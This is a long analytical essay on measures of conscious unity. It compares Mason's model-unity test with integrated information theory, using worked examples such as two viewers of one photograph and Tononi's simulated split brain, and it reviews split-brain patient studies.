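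Timing alone can account for much of the synchrony. In *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses*, Varlet and Grootswagers (2024) ran simulations that changed which pictures people saw but kept the timing constant. This reduced synchrony only marginally. The usual measures may therefore capture when things happen to two people better than what those things are. Mason's test would need more than these measures, because R and U describe which states go together.

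Varlet and Richardson want to make the interaction between people the primary unit of study, and they treat the flow of information between two people as part of a single system. In one experiment they describe, people swung hand-held pendulums while watching each other, and their movements drifted towards a common rhythm without any instruction. The timing of one swing relative to the other is a property of the pair, so you can't measure it by observing one person alone.

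Mason also suggests that mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, might bring two people closer to model unity. A pair can count as one system when we explain how two people keep time, but that gives no reason to think there is anything it is like to have both people's experiences together.

### Does the joint distribution belong to the pair?

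One reply to the common-cause objection uses the requirement in Mason's 2019 paper that a system's probability distribution must be inherent in it. The link between compact discs in a stack is not inherent. Mason treats a television the same way, because it is like a flicker book, which is like a stack of pictures. Alice's and Bob's brains each have an inherent distribution, but Mason could say that the pair does not, and that M therefore does not apply to it.

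This gives the right answer, but the example of the discs does not fully support it. The discs are related only because someone stacked them, whereas Alice's and Bob's activity matches when they watch the same thing, whether or not anyone thinks of them as a pair. To exclude this match, "inherent" has to mean something like "produced by connections within the system". One then has to say which connections count and how many are enough, and this is the question about joined brains that Mason hoped model unity would help to answer.

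Mason gives no criterion, though he suggests that a high value of Φ, the measure of integration in integrated information theory, might correspond to an inherent distribution. He also says that one can use his theory to find the content of a consciousness without settling the matter. That is reasonable if one already knows where the conscious system ends, but in the case of Alice and Bob, that is what is in dispute. And if Φ separates them, M contributes nothing to the separation.

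In 2021, Mason described preparing systems for comparison with integrated information theory by repeatedly removing any node that has no influence on the system's future or places no constraint on its past. This would exclude the piece of paper, because the points in the lower half of the photograph affect neither Alice's nodes nor each other. It would not separate Alice from Bob, because all of their nodes would stay if they are neurons that affect others in the same brain.

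### Taking the shared scene into account

Another reply is to ask whether Alice and Bob are still related once we take the photograph into account. Conditional mutual information measures this:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) ]

Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits that X gives about Y to someone who already knows Z. For Alice and Bob, Z is the photograph. Since each photograph fixes both rows, all the probabilities inside the logarithm are 1 and the result is zero. Someone who has the photograph learns nothing about Bob's row by looking at Alice's.

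But the photograph also fixes every point within Alice's row. Someone who has it learns nothing about her middle point from her left-hand point, so the three points in her row become unrelated too. Mason's search recovered the grid and the order of the greys from how shades vary together between photographs, and no shade varies once the photograph is fixed. The same problem affects the two sides of Alice's visual cortex, which also receive parts of one scene. Someone who conditions on the scene for Alice and Bob but not for the two sides of Alice's brain has already assumed that Alice and Bob are separate subjects and that the two sides are not.

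A real brain's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. If two of Alice's nodes tend to vary together across showings, this dependence would remain after the conditioning, and it might reflect connections between them. So the reply is more promising for brains than for photographs. But it is an open question whether the remaining dependence would be regular enough to yield a map of the visual field.

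Applying the idea to M itself also raises a difficulty, as a short calculation (not in Mason's papers) shows. Suppose first that R and U stay the same for all photographs. Calculating the EFE for each photograph and averaging the results gives the original EFE, so M is still 0.441.

Now suppose that each photograph gets its own R and U. In one photograph, Alice's row is white, white, light grey, and Bob's is dark grey, dark grey, black. A single model can fit this state perfectly, and no other state fits as well, so the model leaves 0 bits of ambiguity. Alice's separate model can also fit her row perfectly, but it fits light grey, light grey, white equally well, so it leaves 1 bit of ambiguity. Bob's model also leaves 1 bit, so μ is +2 bits for the division between them.

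The same method gives a value in bits for any group of nodes in a single photograph. If all four shades remain possible, the value is 2 bits when the group shows one shade, 1 bit when it shows two, and 0 when it shows three or more. Dividing the nodes into groups never lowers the total value, so each photograph on its own has model unity. Conditioning on the photograph reduces the mutual information between Alice and Bob to zero, but neither way of conditioning M separates them.

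A *Markov blanket* is a set of boundary variables that, when conditioned on, make the inside of a system independent of the outside. Alice's blanket would consist roughly of her sense organs and muscles, since her brain and the world affect each other through them. Mason suggests that if a system has model unity but would lose it by growing much larger, its boundary may sometimes resemble a Markov blanket. In the case of the two viewers, the boundaries differ because the unified system includes Bob, while Alice's blanket leaves him out. But blankets alone do not pick out Alice as the right system either, since a single neuron can have a blanket, and so can Alice and Bob as a pair.

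Conditioning can even create dependence. Two coins tossed separately have no mutual information. But if someone knows whether the coins match, seeing one reveals the other, and the conditional mutual information is one bit. The same could happen if Alice and Bob talk while they watch. Both brains shape the conversation, and it affects both brains in turn, so conditioning on it could make the brains look more closely related than they are.

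### Two sleepers

The common input disappears if Alice and Bob are asleep. Mason thinks a brain's learned biases do not depend on current input, and he notes that activity in REM sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams, again resembles waking activity.

If Alice's learned regularities persist while she dreams, a single model should still suit her visual cortex. Bob's dreams would have similar regularities, but at any given moment he would be dreaming of something else. Mason's figures indicate that, in the ideal case, M would be negative for two independent dreamers, as it was for the original Alice and Bob, and positive for two parts of one dreamer's visual cortex, as it was for two rows of one photograph. Unlike conditioning on the photograph, this reply separates the two people and keeps the regularities within each of them.

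There is some evidence that two people's brain activity does not match without a common input. Hasson and colleagues found this when their participants were in the dark. *Processing of the same narrative stimuli elicits common functional connectivity dynamics* (2023) sorted brain activity into four patterns and measured how often two people showed the same pattern at the same time. Matches were no more frequent than chance at rest and slightly more frequent during a film, with a median of 0.05 on an index where zero means chance. But the participants without a common input were resting, not dreaming, and neither study fitted relational models to their activity.

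In an experiment with real sleepers, if Alice and Bob both go to bed at eleven, they may pass through deep sleep and dreaming at similar times, so their activity could rise and fall together. Comparing them only during REM sleep would reduce this problem.

It is harder to know what the result would show about two people who are awake. Mason's theory implies that when a brain changes how it functions, its distribution changes, and the best R and U change with it. A finding of unity or separateness during a dream therefore doesn't automatically hold during a film. Using the sleepers to answer the objection also requires letting their negative M override the positive M of the same two people when they are awake, and Mason's definition contains no such rule. This is still the best of the three replies, because it uses regularities that a brain can produce for itself.

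### Predicting the future of the whole

Mason's test ignores the order in which states occur. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Tractatus de Conscientia*, propose a measure of unity that uses it. They compare how well the state of the whole system predicts its future with how well the state of each part predicts that part's own future:

C = I(S_t; S_{t+Δ}) − Σ I(S_t⁽ⁱ⁾; S_{t+Δ}⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here S_t is the state of the system at time t, S_t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state of part i, and Δ is a chosen interval. Like Mason, they take the lowest value over partitions, but only over those admissible for the system. They also require the whole to predict later reports and actions better than the summed contributions of the separate parts do. This second condition is meant to exclude integration that never affects what the system does or says.

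The photographs have no order in time, so they cannot provide a test of this proposal. A simpler example can. Alice and Bob each have one node, which copies a light on a screen in front of them, and each of them reports whether the light is on. Nothing passes between them. Both scores depend on what the screens show. (The examples and figures are not from Sienicki and Sienicki.)

| What the screens show | Score for the future state | Score for later reports |
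|---|---|---|
| Both show the same light, which stays on or stays off | −1 bit | −1 bit |
| Alice's light is random, and Bob's shows the same signal one moment later | +1 bit | 0 bits |
| Bob's light is random, and Alice's next light is on if their present lights differ | +1 bit | +1 bit |

In the first case, each node predicts its own future perfectly, so the parts have one bit each. The whole has only one bit, because both nodes carry the same information. In the second case, neither node predicts its own future, but Alice's present light matches Bob's next one, so the whole predicts one bit. In the third case, neither light alone predicts anything, but together they determine Alice's next light and her next report. Alice and Bob pass both conditions, even though the relationship between their lights comes entirely from the broadcast.

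Sienicki and Sienicki recognise much of this. In *Tractatus de Conscientia*, they wrote that a negative score can mean that the parts are redundantly coupled, as in the first case, or that the partition is poor. Later that year, in *The New Tractatus Program* (2026), they warned that common inputs can make the score positive, and called the score only a schematic candidate for a measure of integration. They want a more developed version to distinguish synergy, redundancy and common causes. Synergy is information that the parts give only in combination. In the third case all the information is synergy, and it still has a common cause, so finding synergy would not be enough to rule one out.

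Varlet and Richardson give a similar warning about transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps predict another's future. Common input is especially likely to inflate it when two people share an environment, so they think claims about causes should rest on experiments that disturb the system. Suppose a wire connected Alice's node to Bob's, so that his copied hers one moment later. The sequence of states could be the same as in the second broadcast. But forcing Alice's node into a different state would change Bob's next report if there were a wire, but not if there were only a broadcast.

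## A simulated brain cut in two

In integrated information theory (IIT), the main rival to Mason's account, whether a system is one also depends on what changes elsewhere when a node is forced into a new state. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed that a system is conscious to the extent that it has many possible states and cannot be divided into independent parts. A digital camera's sensor meets only the first condition. With a million photodiodes, each on or off, it has an immense number of possible states, but no photodiode affects any other, so cutting the chip into single photodiodes would not change the picture.

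Tononi (2004) used a simulation in *An information integration theory of consciousness* to work out what this idea implies for a brain with surgically disconnected hemispheres.

### Two hemispheres and a shared input

The simulated network has 17 elements. Two groups of eight represent the hemispheres and are connected in both directions, as the corpus callosum connects the hemispheres of a real brain. The last element represents a structure below the cortex and sends signals to all the others.

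Tononi uses Φ for the amount of information a group of elements can integrate. He defines a *complex* as a group with Φ above zero that is not part of a larger group with a higher Φ. He regards complexes as the subjects of experience, so their number matters as well as their Φ values.

| Group of elements | Links intact | Links cut |
|---|---|---|
| Both hemispheres (16 elements) | complex, 72 bits | not a complex |
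| Each hemisphere (8 elements) | not a complex | complex, 61 bits |
| Both hemispheres and the shared element | complex, 10 bits | complex, low Φ |

Cutting the links replaces one strong complex with two that are nearly as strong. The weak complex in the last row remains after the cut because the shared element still sends the same signals to both sides. Tononi concludes that, in a sense, the hemispheres still form one integrated entity, though they share very little information. He thinks this fits reports that emotional arousal can spread to both hemispheres of split-brain patients.

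### How Tononi calculated Φ

To find the Φ of a group, Tononi first divides it into two parts, A and B. He replaces the output of A with random noise, so that A runs through all the signals it could possibly send, and measures how much information the response of B carries about them. This is the *effective information* from A to B:

EI(A→B) = I(A with maximum entropy; B)

He then does the same from B to A and adds the two results. The sum is the effective information across that division, and he repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the group in two. Because a small part can never exchange much information, Tononi finds the weakest division by comparing each sum with the maximum entropy of the smaller part. Φ is the unadjusted sum for the weakest division.

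The 17 elements form 131,054 groups of two or more, and each has its own set of divisions. Tononi kept the calculation manageable by giving the elements continuous values and normally distributed noise, which let him compute the information directly from the connection strengths.

The sizes of the results depend on how noisy the elements are. Tononi gave the injected noise a strength of 1 and the elements' own noise a strength of only 0.00001, to emphasise the role of the connections. If an element's only input has a weight of 0.5, a single link then carries

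½ log₂(1 + (0.5 / 0.00001)²) ≈ 15.6 bits

With intrinsic noise of 0.01, the same link would carry 5.6 bits. Figures such as 72 and 61 are therefore useful for comparing groups in this network, but they are not estimates for a brain. The split does not depend on the noise setting, because once the links are gone, noise injected into one hemisphere cannot reach the other, and the effective information between them is zero.

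Injecting noise also removes the correlation that the shared element creates between the hemispheres. If the shared element switches randomly between on and off, and one element in each hemisphere copies it, the two copies have one bit of mutual information. But if Tononi replaces the left copy with noise, that copy no longer follows the shared element, and the right copy does not respond to the noise. The same is true in reverse, so the effective information is zero in both directions.

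In an appendix, Tononi mentions that one could instead define complexes with ordinary mutual information, using the variation an isolated system produces by itself. That version would count the two copies in this example as joined. It would have the same trouble with common causes that Mason's test has when two people watch one scene.

### How IIT 4.0 decides whether a system is one

Tononi and his colleagues have revised the theory several times since. The current version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), starts from a table that gives the probability of every next state after someone has set the system to each possible present state. Anything outside the candidate system stays fixed in its current state. The result also depends on the candidate's current state, whereas the 2004 Φ did not depend on the system's state.

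The calculation first finds the next state that the present state most strongly selects. It then replaces some of the connections between parts with noise and measures how far the probability of that next state falls:

φ = p log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability with the connections intact, and p_cut is the probability after the cut. A similar calculation for the past finds the state most likely to have led to the present one, and φ is the smaller of the two results.

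The cuts are *directional*, meaning they can remove a part's inputs, its outputs or both. *System Integrated Information* (2023) explains that this is necessary because a part belongs to a system only if it affects the rest of the system and the rest affects it. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which set out the previous version of the theory, already used one-way cuts.

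The theory evaluates a candidate at its *minimum partition*, the cut that makes the least difference. Larger cuts usually make more difference just because they remove more connections, so before comparing cuts, the theory divides the difference each one makes by the greatest difference such a cut could make.

For example, suppose that two on/off units copy each other. The present state fixes the next one, so p is 1. Replacing both connections with noise reduces the probability to 1/4 and gives a φ of log₂ 4 = 2. Replacing one connection gives 1. Relative to the greatest possible loss, the cuts are equally damaging, and in a tie the theory uses the larger value, so φ is 2. (Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an "ibit", because φ does not add up like ordinary bits.)

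Now suppose the second unit copies the first but sends nothing back. A cut from the second unit to the first removes no connection, so φ is 0.

| Two on/off units | Φ in 2004 | φ in IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 2 ibits |
| One copies the other, and nothing returns | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both copy a third unit outside the pair | 0 | 0 |

The middle row matters for the simulated brain because the shared element may only send signals and receive none, as Tononi's description suggests. If so, no group that contains it can have a positive φ. In the current theory, the weak complex spanning both hemispheres would disappear, and the hemispheres would no longer be one entity in that sense.

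### Only the maximum counts

IIT 4.0 rules out that complex for a second reason. Complexes could overlap in the 2004 theory, but the *exclusion postulate* now allows only the candidate with the highest φ among those that share any units. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, all three units together have a φ of 0.13, but two of them have 0.17, so those two form the complex. The third is left out, even though the three units together are also an integrated system. The search then starts again among the remaining units.

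This rule applies to the question of how many connections it takes to join two brains. Suppose someone removes the callosal links of Tononi's network a few at a time, and each hemisphere's own value stays at 61 bits. The intermediate value below is made up for illustration, and the example leaves out the weak complex with the shared element.

| Φ of the two hemispheres together | Overlap allowed, as in 2004 | Only the maximum counts |
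|---|---|---|
| 72 bits | one complex | one complex |
| 30 bits | three complexes: the whole and each hemisphere | two complexes |
| 0 bits | two complexes | two complexes |

If complexes are subjects of experience, the 2004 rule implies that a weakly connected brain has three. Two people in conversation could also form a weak third subject, since each affects the other. Exclusion avoids this, but it means that one subject abruptly becomes two just below 61 bits, although only a single link may have changed.

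Simulations of larger networks could show where the change happens, but exact calculations quickly become impractical. *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation* (2025) uses machine learning to estimate Φ in 100-node networks with two halves as the connections between the halves vary. The estimates are inaccurate at this size but may still reveal trends. In people the threshold may be low, since *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) describes a patient who kept only a small part of his corpus callosum and performed normally on tasks that usually reveal a disconnection.

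### A cut and a description

Mason's μ and IIT's φ both compare a whole with its parts, and both look for the division least favorable to the whole. But Mason warns against confusing his partitions with those of IIT, because he changes nothing in the system. He compares two descriptions of the same activity to see which leaves fewer possible states. IIT measures how much worse a damaged version of the system determines its own past and future than the intact system does.

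The two tests therefore need different data. Mason's needs only recordings, and 410 observations were enough for six nodes. IIT's requires knowing what the system would do after someone set it to each of its possible states, of which there are 4,096 for six nodes with four levels each. Researchers can easily do this in a simulation but are far from being able to do it in a living brain. Tononi already accepted that Φ would be hard to measure accurately in patients and that researchers would have to rely on approximations.

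They also disagree about several kinds of system. The first three entries for Mason's test follow from his definition, and the last comes from his fourth experiment, in which he scrambled the shades of one row.

| System | IIT | Mason's test |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who watch the same scene without interacting | separate | can have model unity |
| Nodes that are always silent but ready to affect each other | can be one complex | model unity |
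| Nodes that are always silent and have no connections | separate | model unity |
| Two regions whose matching states go by different codes | no effect on φ | the mismatch lowers μ |

Suppose each silent node could be in any of four states but never leaves the lowest. A single model can rank the four uniform states first, so the whole system takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each part of any partition also takes 2 bits, so two parts together take 4 bits and M is 2. The calculation does not involve connections, so the result is the same whether the six neurons are in one brain or in different countries.

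Mason could reply that such a system barely determines a model, because very many models rank the uniform states first. He suggests that a measure of consciousness might include how far the best model stands out from the others. Such a measure would be a reason to doubt that permanently silent nodes are conscious, but it would not distinguish connected silent nodes from unconnected ones.

Tononi accepts a surprising prediction of his own, that a brain in which no neuron was active but every neuron was ready to respond would be conscious, "perhaps that nothing was going on". Conversely, he predicts that a brain would be unconscious if someone stimulated every neuron to fire exactly as yours does but blocked all the synapses between them. Its recordings and its M would be the same as yours.

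A connection can also go unused while the nodes it links are active. Suppose one node switches on only when another reaches the highest of its four levels, and the other never does. Recordings would show no relationship between them. But if noise were applied to the four-level node, it would reach its highest level a quarter of the time, and the effective information from it to the other node would be 0.81 bits. This is a strength of IIT only if an influence that never occurs can matter to an experience. It seems odd that removing such a connection could change what someone feels while all the activity in the brain stays the same.

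### Should causation come first?

Mason's case against starting from causation is fairly modest. He agrees that causes produce a brain's probability distribution, but thinks his results are evidence that a useful theory can leave them out of its definitions. He also thinks IIT has overlooked the smoothness of experience, which his own postulate puts first, so its emphasis may be misplaced. He says a proper discussion would need its own article, and he calls IIT important because nobody yet knows exactly what causation contributes to consciousness. He would like researchers to look for relationships between measures such as M and Φ, much as physicists related heat to pressure.

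His results show that a test defined without causation can give sensible answers for photographs. But the photographs could not have shown that causation matters, because no pixel acts on another. To show that a theory can do without causation, one would need to compare systems with the same joint distribution but different connections, and M must give the same answer for all of them.

IIT's case starts from experience. Albantakis and colleagues argue that every experience is unitary, because anyone who tries to imagine one that is not ends up imagining two unitary experiences. They also hold that something exists physically only if it can affect things and be affected by them, and they trace a similar idea to Plato's *Sophist*. They infer that if an experience exists as one thing, its physical basis must have causal power as one thing, and cutting that basis must destroy some of that power.

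They also argue that the measure should not depend on an outside observer, so they give all possible states equal weight instead of using recorded frequencies. Mason's test depends on recorded frequencies, and a different set of photographs would give a different M. He would presumably reply that the frequencies belong to the brain itself, since its history has made some states more likely than others.

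The weak point in IIT's argument is the step from experience to physics. One can accept that every experience is unitary, and that only things with causal power exist, without accepting that experiences are unified *because* their causal power is irreducible. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step as an inference to a good explanation, so it needs support from successful predictions. IIT's clearest advantage over Mason's test is that it separates Alice from Bob without any extra assumption about which distributions are inherent.

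### Parts that overlap

Both theories have to decide what happens when one region could belong to either of two systems. Suppose that X and Z are regions for sight and hearing, and that the activity of a third region, Y, is regular with each of them. X and Y together have model unity, and so do Y and Z, but X and Z do not. Whether all three have it depends on the numbers, as these invented figures show. (For simplicity, they ignore partitions that divide X, Y or Z.)

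| Nodes covered by one model | Minimum EFE |
|---|---|
| X, Y or Z alone | 3.0 bits each |
| X and Y | 5.0 bits |
| Y and Z | 5.2 bits |
| X and Z | 6.4 bits |
| X, Y and Z | 8.3 bits |

The best partition, which puts X with Y and leaves Z separate, takes 8.0 bits in total. A single model takes 8.3 bits, so the three regions together lack model unity. If the single model had taken only 7.8 bits, all three together would have had model unity, even though X and Z lack it as a pair.

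Mason calls model unity *transitive* if, whenever X and Y together have it and Y and Z together have it, all three together have it too. He does not expect this to hold in general, but thinks it is likely when Y is large. The best model for X and Y and the best model for Y and Z must both fit Y well, so if Y strongly determines its own model, the two must largely agree. The relationships between X and Z are then only a small part of the combined model, so they can do little to disrupt model unity.

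When transitivity fails, as with the 8.3 bits above, maximal subsystems can overlap. Here they are X with Y and Y with Z, since enlarging either pair would destroy its model unity. Mason's second lemma, which equates the maximal subsystems with the parts of the best partition, holds only if that partition is unique and there is no such overlap. To prove it, he supposes that some maximal subsystem is not one of the parts and rules out each way this could happen:

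1. It lies inside a larger part. Every part with more than one node has model unity, so the subsystem could have been larger and was not maximal.
2. It consists of several complete parts. Merging them would give a partition at least as good, so the best partition would not be unique.
3. The best partition splits it and joins one piece to nodes outside. That new part has model unity, so it lies in a second maximal subsystem that overlaps the first.

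The proof works, but no system can meet all the lemma's conditions if every node has the same range of states. Mason does not mention this, though it follows from his definitions. Any two nodes have model unity, so some maximal subsystem contains nodes 1 and 2, and some maximal subsystem contains nodes 2 and 3. If maximal subsystems never overlap, these must be the same subsystem, because both contain node 2. Repeating this step adds every other node to it, so the whole system has model unity, but the lemma covers only systems that lack it.

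Full transitivity has the same consequence, since one can build up the whole system from pairs. Mason's corollary therefore also applies to no systems, because it requires a system that lacks model unity but in which model unity is transitive. His looser suggestion about a large Y is unaffected. To save the lemma, he would need a definition that does not automatically count small groups as unified.

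In practice, Mason has to deal with overlap whenever a system lacks model unity. In the example, the best partition of the wider system assigns Y to X by a margin of 0.2 bits. Y and Z still have model unity as a pair, so someone who recorded only those two regions would take them for a single system.

IIT would also assign Y to only one side, but for a different reason. If X with Y had the highest φ, exclusion would make it a complex and rule out Y with Z. Albantakis and colleagues justify this with the principle that what exists is what exists the most. The rule gives a definite answer that does not depend on which regions someone chose to record, provided the search covers enough of the surroundings. The principle is harder to accept. Even if a higher φ shows that X and Y are more tightly integrated, it is not obvious why that should prevent Y and Z from having any experience together.

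Exclusion allows a brain to have more than one complex, as long as the complexes share no units. *Consciousness* (2015) suggests that a major complex might support a person's everyday experience while one or more minor complexes exist alongside it. Mason's best partition can likewise have many parts, each with its own model.

### Restatements and links from 2026

Recent work on IIT has changed its account of what an experience contains more than its rule for when a system counts as a single whole. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) still use the postulates of IIT 4.0 to identify the complex first, then derive the structure of its experience from the causes and effects within it. They apply unity to the shortest moment of experience, not to a stretch of time.

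Some of their aims resemble Mason's. They try to explain why visual space feels extended, and trace this to grids of neurons with connections in both directions, like those in early visual cortex. Overlapping regions of the grid correspond to "spots" in the visual field, and space would feel fragmented if neighbouring spots did not combine into larger ones. Mason's table R is also meant to recover the layout of the visual field, but his test finds the layout and the unity in one calculation. IIT can establish that a system is unified before working out its spatial structure.

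In *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, Kearney (2026) connects the previous version of IIT with the free energy principle. According to this principle, living things keep themselves stable by minimizing free energy, which is closely related to prediction error. Kearney links the two through *maximum caliber*, a method that assigns probabilities to whole sequences of states while assuming as little as possible beyond given constraints. He defines information as how far a system's actual behaviour deviates from these probabilities, and derives IIT's causes and effects from the same method.

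Kearney still describes unity as IIT does. A system is integrated when the whole yields more information than its parts do separately, with random noise replacing the broken connections. The mathematical link therefore does not make the free energy principle an independent way to decide where a system ends. Kearney also cites an experiment on cultured neurons in which Φ rose and fell with a measure of how much the culture updated its predictions (a rank correlation of 0.879). That suggests a connection between integration and learning, but a correlation over time cannot show which neurons belong to one system.

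Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the causal structure of a brain area should change the corresponding experience even if activity and behaviour stay comparable. This could distinguish IIT from Mason's theory. If the joint distribution stayed exactly the same, Mason's best models would too, so his theory would predict no change in the relationships within the experience. Grasso and colleagues' prediction would be hard to test because a person whose behaviour has not changed would presumably also report that nothing has changed.

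## Split-brain patients

Surgeons have made a cut in living people like the one in Tononi's simulation. When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons can cut the corpus callosum to stop seizures spreading from one hemisphere to the other, an operation called a *callosotomy*. In the older *commissurotomy*, they also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres, such as the anterior commissure. Both operations leave the connections below the cortex intact. Bayne notes in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) that patients can drive and hold down jobs afterwards. Early researchers were baffled to find so little wrong with them.

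The effects appear when an experimenter controls which hemisphere receives information. The right hemisphere receives whatever lies to the left of where a person is looking and mainly controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives whatever lies to the right, mainly controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. This division hardly matters in everyday life, because eye movements bring the same things to both hemispheres. In the laboratory, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen while a word or picture appears on one side, too briefly for the patient to look at it.

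Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga made the classic discoveries in the 1960s. In a typical experiment, the word "key" appears to the left of the dot and "ring" to the right, at the same time. The patient says that she saw only "ring", because that word went to the hemisphere that speaks. But when she has to choose a picture with her left hand, she may pick the key and ignore the ring and the key ring. Nothing she says or does suggests that she saw both words.

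Sperry concluded that each hemisphere has its own awareness. The experiment directly shows a failure of access unity, but phenomenal unity could still be intact.

### Reports from both sides

In 2017, Yair Pinto, Edward de Haan and colleagues challenged Sperry's conclusion in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They gave two patients many trials and used an eye tracker to check where the patients were looking. The patients had to detect and locate items, match the tilt of rectangles, and match or name pictures. They answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words.

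*Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2017 study, answers given with the left hand, the right hand and speech were all well above chance and about equally accurate. The side where an item appeared made a large difference in most tasks. But the study never found that the left hand did best with items on the left, and the right hand and speech with items on the right, as would be expected if each hemisphere saw only its own side and answered only for itself. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient who was better at matching pictures on the left and much better at naming them on the right. Whether he answered with either hand or in words made no difference.

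The patients did no better than chance, however, when they had to say whether two pictures on opposite sides of the midline were the same. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that a split-brain patient is still one conscious agent, who has access to both sides but receives them as separate streams of perception. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of step.

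Their 2020 review brought together researchers who disagree about how to interpret the patients. It lists some comparisons that patients can make without a corpus callosum. They can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other look like a single moving dot. All patients tested so far can also detect and locate a flash anywhere in view. Those who once said they saw "nothing" on the left may therefore have meant that they could not tell what was there.

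The 2023 study tested DDC, one of the patients from 2017. Surgeons had removed his whole corpus callosum and most of his anterior commissure. In the first experiment, he saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds and said whether they were the same. He did better than chance only when both were on the same side. Yet he did not notice that anything was missing when they were on opposite sides. He was highly confident in 52 per cent of those trials, compared with 21 per cent of the others, and remarked that they were much easier.

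Pinto and colleagues suggest that a fast, automatic comparison normally goes through the corpus callosum, and that DDC still relies on this comparison without knowing he has lost it. A slower, deliberate route might survive. To test this, they showed him a square or a circle on one side, then a question mark or an X on the same or the opposite side. He had to answer "X" if he saw an X, and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark.

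| | Both items on one side | Items on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 74.2% correct | 80.8% correct |
| Question-mark trials only | 58.7% correct | 68.7% correct |

The scores do not support Pinto and colleagues' claim of "almost perfect recollection" of the shape. The totals imply that DDC got about nine in ten of the X trials right, so he could usually tell an X from a question mark. On the question-mark trials, he was therefore mostly choosing between two shapes and would have scored about 50 per cent by guessing. There were at most 48 such trials for each arrangement. Someone who always recognised the question mark but guessed the shape would score 58.7 per cent or better about one time in seven, and 68.7 per cent or better less than one time in a hundred. Some information therefore probably did cross between the hemispheres, but it is strange that the clearest evidence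 of memory comes from the trials that should have been harder.

### How information might get across

One hemisphere could inform the other through the body. For example, the speaking hemisphere might use a slight movement of the eyes or face to work out which of a few known items the other has seen. Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz argue that such *cross-cueing* can explain much of the apparent unity. If they are right, the hemispheres cooperate much as Alice and Bob would if she tapped him on the arm, and the tap would not be evidence that Alice and Bob share an experience.

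Pinto and colleagues reply that patients have no reason to develop elaborate cues, since eye movements keep both hemispheres informed in everyday life. They also estimate that a cue carries at most about one bit, too little for most of the tasks in the 2017 study. This is a reasonable defence of that study, but not of DDC's second experiment, where the shape was either a square or a circle and one bit was enough. For that experiment, they argue that the patient would notice a deliberate cue, and that no patient has mentioned using one. They add that an earlier patient, with only part of his corpus callosum cut, failed at comparing shapes even with a delay between them, so extra time for cueing probably doesn't explain DDC's success.

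Which hand a patient uses may also be less informative than it looks. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper part, so the right hemisphere might point with the right hand without sending any information to the left hemisphere. Pinto and colleagues doubt that this control is fine enough for pointing, and the 2020 review treats the question as unsettled. Control of the same-side arm would not explain how patients name things on the left, but Bayne notes that the right hemisphere of some patients can produce speech.

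Information could also cross below the cortex. For instance, the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, receives visual signals from both hemispheres and sends signals to both. If information crosses this way, the 2017 results are evidence of communication within the brain. But the patients' hemispheres would then still be connected, so the patients would not be an example of one mind in two disconnected halves.

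The other problem is the small number of patients, with two in the 2017 study and one in the 2023 study. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* reports on four new patients in Germany. The three who have no corpus callosum left showed the classic pattern. One of them, TJ, said she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand. Yet when they touched a finger of that hand, she could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand. She got all 26 such trials right across both hands. When she had to show the matching spot on the *other* hand, she got four out of 30 right.

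The bedside tests were short, and some of the differences between patients were small. Patient NR, whose corpus callosum is completely cut, named three of five objects in his left hand, which counted as a failure because it fell just short of statistical significance. The patient whose corpus callosum is partly intact named four of five, which counted as a success. TJ's results are much harder to explain by chance.

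The two groups have also tried a similar task. At a symposium published as *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (de Haan, Miller and colleagues, 2026), Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients had done a computerized version of the 2017 task with eye tracking, and that he found no sign of unified control. De Haan said there that in his patients the kind of answer made no difference, even when they were highly confident. Both may be right about their own patients, because patients differ in which bundles surgeons cut, how much speech the right hemisphere has, and how long they have had to adapt. Until both groups test the same people on the same tasks, general claims about "the split brain" rest on a handful of patients.

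### Correlation after the cut

Brain scans avoid some of the problems with relying on patients' answers, since a patient can lie still without responding to anything. Researchers measure how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together, and call this correlation *functional connectivity*. The name is a little misleading because two regions can be correlated without being connected.

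Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found widespread disruption of correlated activity between the hemispheres in patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. Patients who kept some fibres at the back still had widespread correlations, even with only 1 cm of the *splenium*, the rearmost part of the corpus callosum.

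Activity in the two hemispheres remains partly correlated even without the major fibres between them. Uddin (2008) found networks spanning both hemispheres in a patient whose surgeons had cut all of these fibres, and suggested that structures below the cortex help to coordinate the two sides. Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues (2024), in *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, often found activity on both sides in networks for the primary senses, but often on only one side in networks that combine information. *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional* (2017) also concludes that connections outside the corpus callosum play a part.

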